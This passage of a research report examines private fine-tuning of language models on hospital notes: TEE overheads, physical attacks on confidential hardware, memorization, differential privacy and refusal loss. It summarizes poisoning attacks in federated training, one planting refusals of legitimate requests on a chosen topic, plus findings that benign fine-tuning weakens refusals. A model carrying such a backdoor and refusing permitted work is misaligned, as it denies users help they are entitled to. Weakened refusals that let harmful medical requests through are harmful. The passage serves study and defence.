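*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. In these tests, each GPU trained on different examples and exchanged gradients with the others in many small encrypted messages. The newer B200s encrypt the direct links between GPUs, which probably explains much of the improvement.

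Neither study tested LoRA, which should reduce this problem because GPUs that train on different notes exchange gradients only for the small LoRA matrices. A hospital that trains on one GPU avoids the exchange.

Measurements also suggest that protected hardware only slightly slows a model answering requests on a single GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's older H100, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. But software can affect throughput more than hardware does. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on one B200, the loss was under 1% with well-configured software and 35% to 39% with an unmodified version.

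### Attacks on the hardware

Three recent physical attacks show that data in a TEE can be accessed, contrary to the claim in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025), which proposes protected hardware for medical AI on Google Cloud. All three use a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The table draws on accounts by KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM, and by the news sites CyberInsider and The Hacker News, in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

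| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Extracted data from protected servers with the older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to the memory connection | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Under $200 | Read protected memory and altered the launch fingerprint on Intel TDX |

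*Recent physical attacks on trusted execution environments.*

TEE.fail is a side-channel attack, which works out secrets from signals the hardware gives off, in this case encrypted memory traffic. DDRop instead blocks some memory updates, so the processor keeps using old data without detecting the error. DDRop affects both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, but the researchers read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode.

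In its October 2025 announcement, *TEE.fail*, Intel maintained its position that its products do not protect against physical attacks of this type. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia has acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider.

That position leaves a serious gap, because the hospital wants to keep out the cloud operator, which has physical access to the servers. But these attacks require handling the hardware, so the protection still helps against a remote intruder or an administrator who has access only to the software.

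Forged attestation widens the danger beyond the machine that was attacked. Someone who has extracted the keys from one machine could make an unprotected machine look protected and receive the hospital's notes there, without tampering with the server the hospital meant to use. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine.

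SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can also divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A hospital can reduce the risk by choosing an operator with strong physical security and accepting attestation only from specific processors known to be in that operator's buildings.

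### The model still remembers the notes

Encryption and protected hardware hide the training data from the machine's operator, but they produce nearly the same weights as ordinary training. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits entirely under encryption. The network classified 90.35% of test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for an identical network trained without encryption. A confidential GPU runs the same training program as any other GPU. A model that would memorize Maria Keller's note in ordinary training would also memorize it under either protection.

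The privacy risk therefore depends partly on who receives the weights. Frery and colleagues' design leaves the LoRA file with the hospital, and in Zhang and colleagues' design the server holds only encrypted updates. Xie and colleagues' method gives the finished LoRA file to the provider, who could run extraction attacks on it. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their security claims. In all three cases, people who use the model may still be able to extract training text.

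Limiting what the model memorizes also requires DP. In Frery and colleagues' design, the hospital computes the LoRA gradients itself, so it could clip them and add noise without any encrypted arithmetic. When the server does everything under encryption, clipping adds another slow nonlinear step because it depends on the length of each gradient. On a confidential GPU, DP-SGD runs as ordinary software. If the attestation is sound, the hospital can also confirm that the provider is running the approved version, which adds the noise.

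## Instruction-following, refusals and rare cases after private adaptation

An instruction-tuned model follows instructions, keeps to a format and refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning it on discharge notes can weaken these abilities, with or without privacy protection. Keeping the notes private also means that outsiders can't check them for errors or sabotage, and differential privacy tends to remove most of what the notes could teach the model about rare diseases.

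### Why fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning lowers the error on the new examples, and nothing in its objective rewards the model for keeping its other abilities, which depend on the same weights. Suppose g_new is the gradient of the error on the hospital's notes and g_old is the gradient of the error on tasks the model could already do. A small training step with learning rate η changes the old error by about

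−η × (g_old · g_new)

Training on the new records also reduces the error on earlier tasks if the gradients of the two errors point in similar directions, and increases it if they point in opposing directions. When every training answer is a discharge note, no example shows a refusal or a one-sentence reply, so nothing in the training data corrects the model if it becomes less likely to produce them.

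*A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario to turn therapists' scratch notes into structured progress notes. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B Chat on 25,164 of the centre's old notes. The model got better at predicting such notes but worse at writing them on request. Its drafts were too short, left out important details and often misrepresented the scratch notes. Versions that then had supervised fine-tuning added stock phrases from the old records, such as a statement about COVID-19 precautions that the therapist had never mentioned. Supervised fine-tuning alone worked better, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct tuned this way on fewer than 1,000 notes was good enough for a pilot with ten therapists.

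In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in seven instruction-tuned models with up to 80 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 60,000 examples, half general and half legal or medical, and compared the tuned version with the original on 28 benchmarks.

| What they measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
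| Covering the points an answer needs | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

*Change from the original model after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, averaged by model family (Thede and colleagues).*

A law firm may want shorter, plainer answers, but not ones that leave out relevant points. A general knowledge test can overlook such changes. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher than before on general knowledge and instruction-following, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. Even within one test, a stable average can be misleading. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* describes how newly right answers to medical questions can offset newly wrong ones.

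### When refusals weaken

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect on newer models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical requests. The requests use realistic clinical wording and cover ten categories, including covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. GPT-5 judged the answers.

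| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "Medical-Finetuned" | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | 22.6% |

*Unsafe answers from two general models and four medical ones.*

The results vary too widely for medical training in itself to be the cause. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because a medical model trained from the base model, without the developer's instruction tuning, never had those refusals in the first place. Results for individual models also differ between tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical training consistently improved safety, while Aloe and two other medical models got worse.

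In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, making 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main LoRA tests, all 21 models tuned on the general instruction set Alpaca crossed that threshold, but none of the 21 tuned on medical examination questions did.

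This only partly reassures a hospital, because drafting a note on request is more like general instruction data than exam questions. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that merely reformatting the answers in harmless training data can strengthen or weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found weaker refusals after training on the same kind of medical questions. In Cao and colleagues' tests, runs that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates up to 26 points apart. A hospital therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use.

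Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal vectors to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it worked as well as before in all of them. At the last position before the answer, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. So these models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but that information had less effect on the answer.

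### Ways to limit the damage

As in continued pretraining, the most common remedy is to mix in general data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) used 83% general and 17% medical data. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* also added general data for this purpose. This does not reliably work. The losses in Thede and colleagues' table occurred with a mixture that was half general data, and removing that half made some abilities worse and others better.

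A second approach is to keep the weights close to where they started, with a low learning rate, few steps or a low LoRA rank. Thede and colleagues found that lower ranks reduced forgetting but also reduced what the model learned about law. Stopping early gives refusals limited protection, because the damage starts quickly. In the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked step by step, compliance by the models with weakened refusals rose 9 points in the first 25 of 200 steps and 22 points by the end.

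A third approach trains on the records with the base model and then adds the resulting change to the instruction-tuned one:

new weights = instruction-tuned weights + λ × (domain-trained weights − base weights)

where λ sets the strength of the domain update. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, tested a close relative, which blends the two finished models and so weakens both updates. Their clinical model came from continued pretraining of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 282 billion tokens, including notes from University of Florida Health.

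| Model | Following instructions | Medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model | 0.224 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.525 | 0.685 |
| Blend, 70% towards Instruct | 0.517 | 0.697 |

*Scores before any task-specific fine-tuning (Lyu and colleagues).*

The clinical model scores low on following instructions because its base model had no instruction tuning, not because it lost the ability. The blend gains nearly all of that ability without any records or further training, and making nine blends took 40 minutes. A blend with more of the clinical model also scored highest after fine-tuning on hospital-course summaries, at 0.295, compared with 0.264 for the clinical model and 0.271 for Llama Instruct. Blending does not protect privacy, because the result still contains part of the update learned from the notes.

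Preference training after adaptation can repair some of the damage. In Thede and colleagues' legal tests, it reduced the Llama models' loss in instruction-following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Refusals may need to be repaired separately. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction in the original model's internal vectors that leads to refusals, then strengthens it in the fine-tuned weights. The method needs a set of harmful requests but no patient records. In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, it cut the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%. Before the repair, the same model had refused every harmful request put to it plainly, so a test using only plain requests would have missed the weakness.

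Another option is to train on safe examples from the same field. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors from an online service. A language model rewrote 45,000 of the replies to make them safer, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these. The researchers then varied the share of training examples from a safety set of the reviewed replies and others chosen by an algorithm.

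| Share from the safety set | Safe answers, Llama | Medical quality, Llama | Safe answers, Qwen | Medical quality, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

*Results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B (Shi and colleagues).*

Training on safer answers barely reduces medical quality. The safety improvement is measured against training on the unscreened replies, so the table doesn't show whether the best version is as safe as the untuned model.

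### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Shi and colleagues could fix the unsafe replies because they had access to all of them. By their scoring, only 28% of the original replies were relatively safe, even though doctors had written them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to score and rewrite the replies. To do the same with confidential notes, a hospital would have to send them to the provider. To avoid that, it would need to use an open-weight model on its own servers or have its own clinicians do the work.

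A commercial service can normally screen uploaded training examples for harmful content, but stronger privacy protection leaves it less to screen, and it can't check disguised embeddings or encrypted notes at all. The data holder is then solely responsible for finding wrong dosages, outdated advice and biased descriptions of patients. In a federation, no single party can read all the examples, so one hospital's errors can reach every partner through the joint model.

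A participant can also cause harm deliberately. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that harmful examples in the training data weaken refusals more than harmless data does. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack in which malicious participants train a joint model to refuse legitimate requests on a topic they choose. In a simulated federation where each participant had 500 general instruction examples, the joint model became less helpful and less safe overall when 20% of participants were malicious, which would make the attack easier to notice. A smaller group of attackers could be harder to detect.

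Researchers have proposed defences for both the participants and the server. *FedDetox* (2026) has each participant filter its own examples with a small safety classifier before training. This helps an honest hospital that doesn't know its data contain unsafe text, but a malicious one can switch the filter off. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) checks the LoRA updates for signs of malicious training, without access to the examples.

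That second defence requires inspecting individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Hiding them protects them from attack but makes sabotage harder to trace. With a few hospitals bound by contract, secure aggregation is probably the better choice, because the partners know one another and can test the joint model before using it. These tests need no patient records and should compare the joint model with the original on refusals, including unexpected refusals of ordinary clinical questions.

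### A disease with five notes among 10,000

To see how DP affects learning about a rare disease, suppose that five of the hospital's 10,000 notes are about porphyria and 500 are about gallstones. The hospital trains its model with DP-SGD for three passes, in 30 updates that each use about 1,000 notes. On average, 59% of the batches contain no porphyria notes.

Each note's gradient has length C after clipping. Most of it concerns layout and common phrases, so suppose a tenth of it pushes the weights in the direction that links the disease to its treatment. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in that direction over 30 updates typically totals √30 × C, or about 5.5C.

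| | Gallstones | Porphyria | Porphyria, 20 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the disease | 500 of 10,000 | 5 of 10,000 | 100 of 200,000 |
| Times used in training | 1,500 | 15 | 300 |
| Combined push | 150C | 1.5C | 30C |
| Typical noise | 5.5C | 5.5C | 5.5C |

*A simplified calculation that assumes every note on a disease pushes equally hard throughout training.*

The push from the gallstone notes is 27 times the noise, while that from the porphyria notes is about a quarter of it. Clipping may weaken the porphyria push further if those notes have unusually large gradients. The last column shows that a federation of twenty hospitals can learn about porphyria at the same noise multiplier if each hospital uses a tenth of its notes per update and they share the task of adding noise.

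A strict privacy guarantee prevents a model from learning the right treatment for a rare case from five notes at a single hospital. At ε = 0.1, group privacy lets the five notes raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. A model that would name the right treatment 2% of the time without those notes could name it at most about 3.3% of the time with them. At ε = 1 the factor is 148, so the guarantee would allow the model to learn the treatment, but the noise added for privacy may still prevent it.

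Theory supports the general pattern. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal accuracy to three causes: differences in the strength of each group's distinguishing features, heavier clipping of groups with large gradients, and fewer examples from minority groups.

Measurements on language models are less consistent. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that DP fine-tuning can make models worse at telling positive from negative examples that concern protected groups. The effect depended on the dataset and the strength of the privacy protection. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found less stereotyping when models scored sentences, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to writing text or answering questions. Neither study measured accuracy on rare diseases.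 The nearest evidence suggests that it may suffer. In ContinuousBench, DP removed nearly all new facts even though each appeared in about 200 records, and PrivMedChat's bias towards the most common answer remained after DP fine-tuning.

The patients for whom DP lowers accuracy most may also need its protection most. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted test records in a set of coloured digit images. An audit found a privacy loss of at least 1.145 for a record from a minority group and 0.043 for one from the majority. A filter designed to reduce memorization also removed more minority records, which lowered accuracy for that group. If the same holds for text, Maria Keller's note is among the easiest to extract from a model trained without DP, and a model trained with DP would learn less from it than from most other notes.

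The hospital can't easily measure the loss either. If it kept all five porphyria notes for testing and the model got all five right, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%, since a model with that error rate would still get all five right 5% of the time. As with local facts, it is safer to supply the relevant guideline, or the patient's earlier notes, in the prompt.

### MedPriv-Bench

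Putting a patient's notes in the prompt creates another risk, because the answer may repeat sensitive details that the reader doesn't need. *MEDPRIV-BENCH* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 2,938 cases based on published case reports. A language model added invented sensitive facts to each report, such as homelessness, drug use, depression or a prominent job. A second model wrote a medical question that is easier to answer well with those facts, and a third wrote a reference answer that takes them into account without stating them. For example, the answer might recommend checking how the patient will store medication without mentioning that the patient lives in a car.

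The benchmark scores answer quality from 0 to 5 against a list of points the answer should cover. It measures privacy with a trained classifier that decides whether the answer reveals each sensitive fact. The classifier is stricter than human reviewers, flagging 55.4% of facts on average across seven models, compared with their 35.5%.

The researchers fine-tuned the medical model Med42-v2-8B with LoRA on 885 of the discreet answers and repeated the training with two other random seeds. They also tested a form of local DP that does not change the weights but randomly replaces words as the model generates text.

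| Version of Med42-v2-8B | Answer quality | Sensitive facts revealed | Answers revealing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3.87 | 72.8% | 85.5% |
| Instructed to protect privacy | 3.71 | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuned, first seed | 4.25 | 38.9% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned, second seed | 4.08 | 49.5% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuned, third seed | 4.03 | 51.0% | 62.9% |
| Local DP | 3.03 | 20.5% | 31.3% |

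*Results on 738 test cases (Guan and colleagues).*

Fine-tuning improved quality and made the model repeat facts from the prompt less often with every seed, but the paper's headline repetition rate of 38.9% comes from the best of three runs, and the average was 46.5%. Training on a quarter of the examples gave 51.4%, about the same as the two weaker runs on the full set, so the benefit of more examples is uncertain. These rates don't show whether anyone could extract the training records from the model's weights.

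Local DP revealed the fewest facts but greatly reduced quality, and its formal guarantee is weak. At each step, the software picks from a list of the model's most likely next words. That list depends on the patient's record, so a word that is possible with one record may be impossible with another. The guarantee assumes the list is fixed, so it doesn't cover the record. Even the privacy loss it does count, ε = 1 per token, adds up to 300 for a 300-token answer.

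Limiting answer length was simpler. In a separate test on GPT-5-nano, which already had an instruction to protect privacy, a 100-word limit cut the share of answers that revealed at least one sensitive fact from 54.6% to 14.8%, while quality fell only from 4.88 to 4.53.
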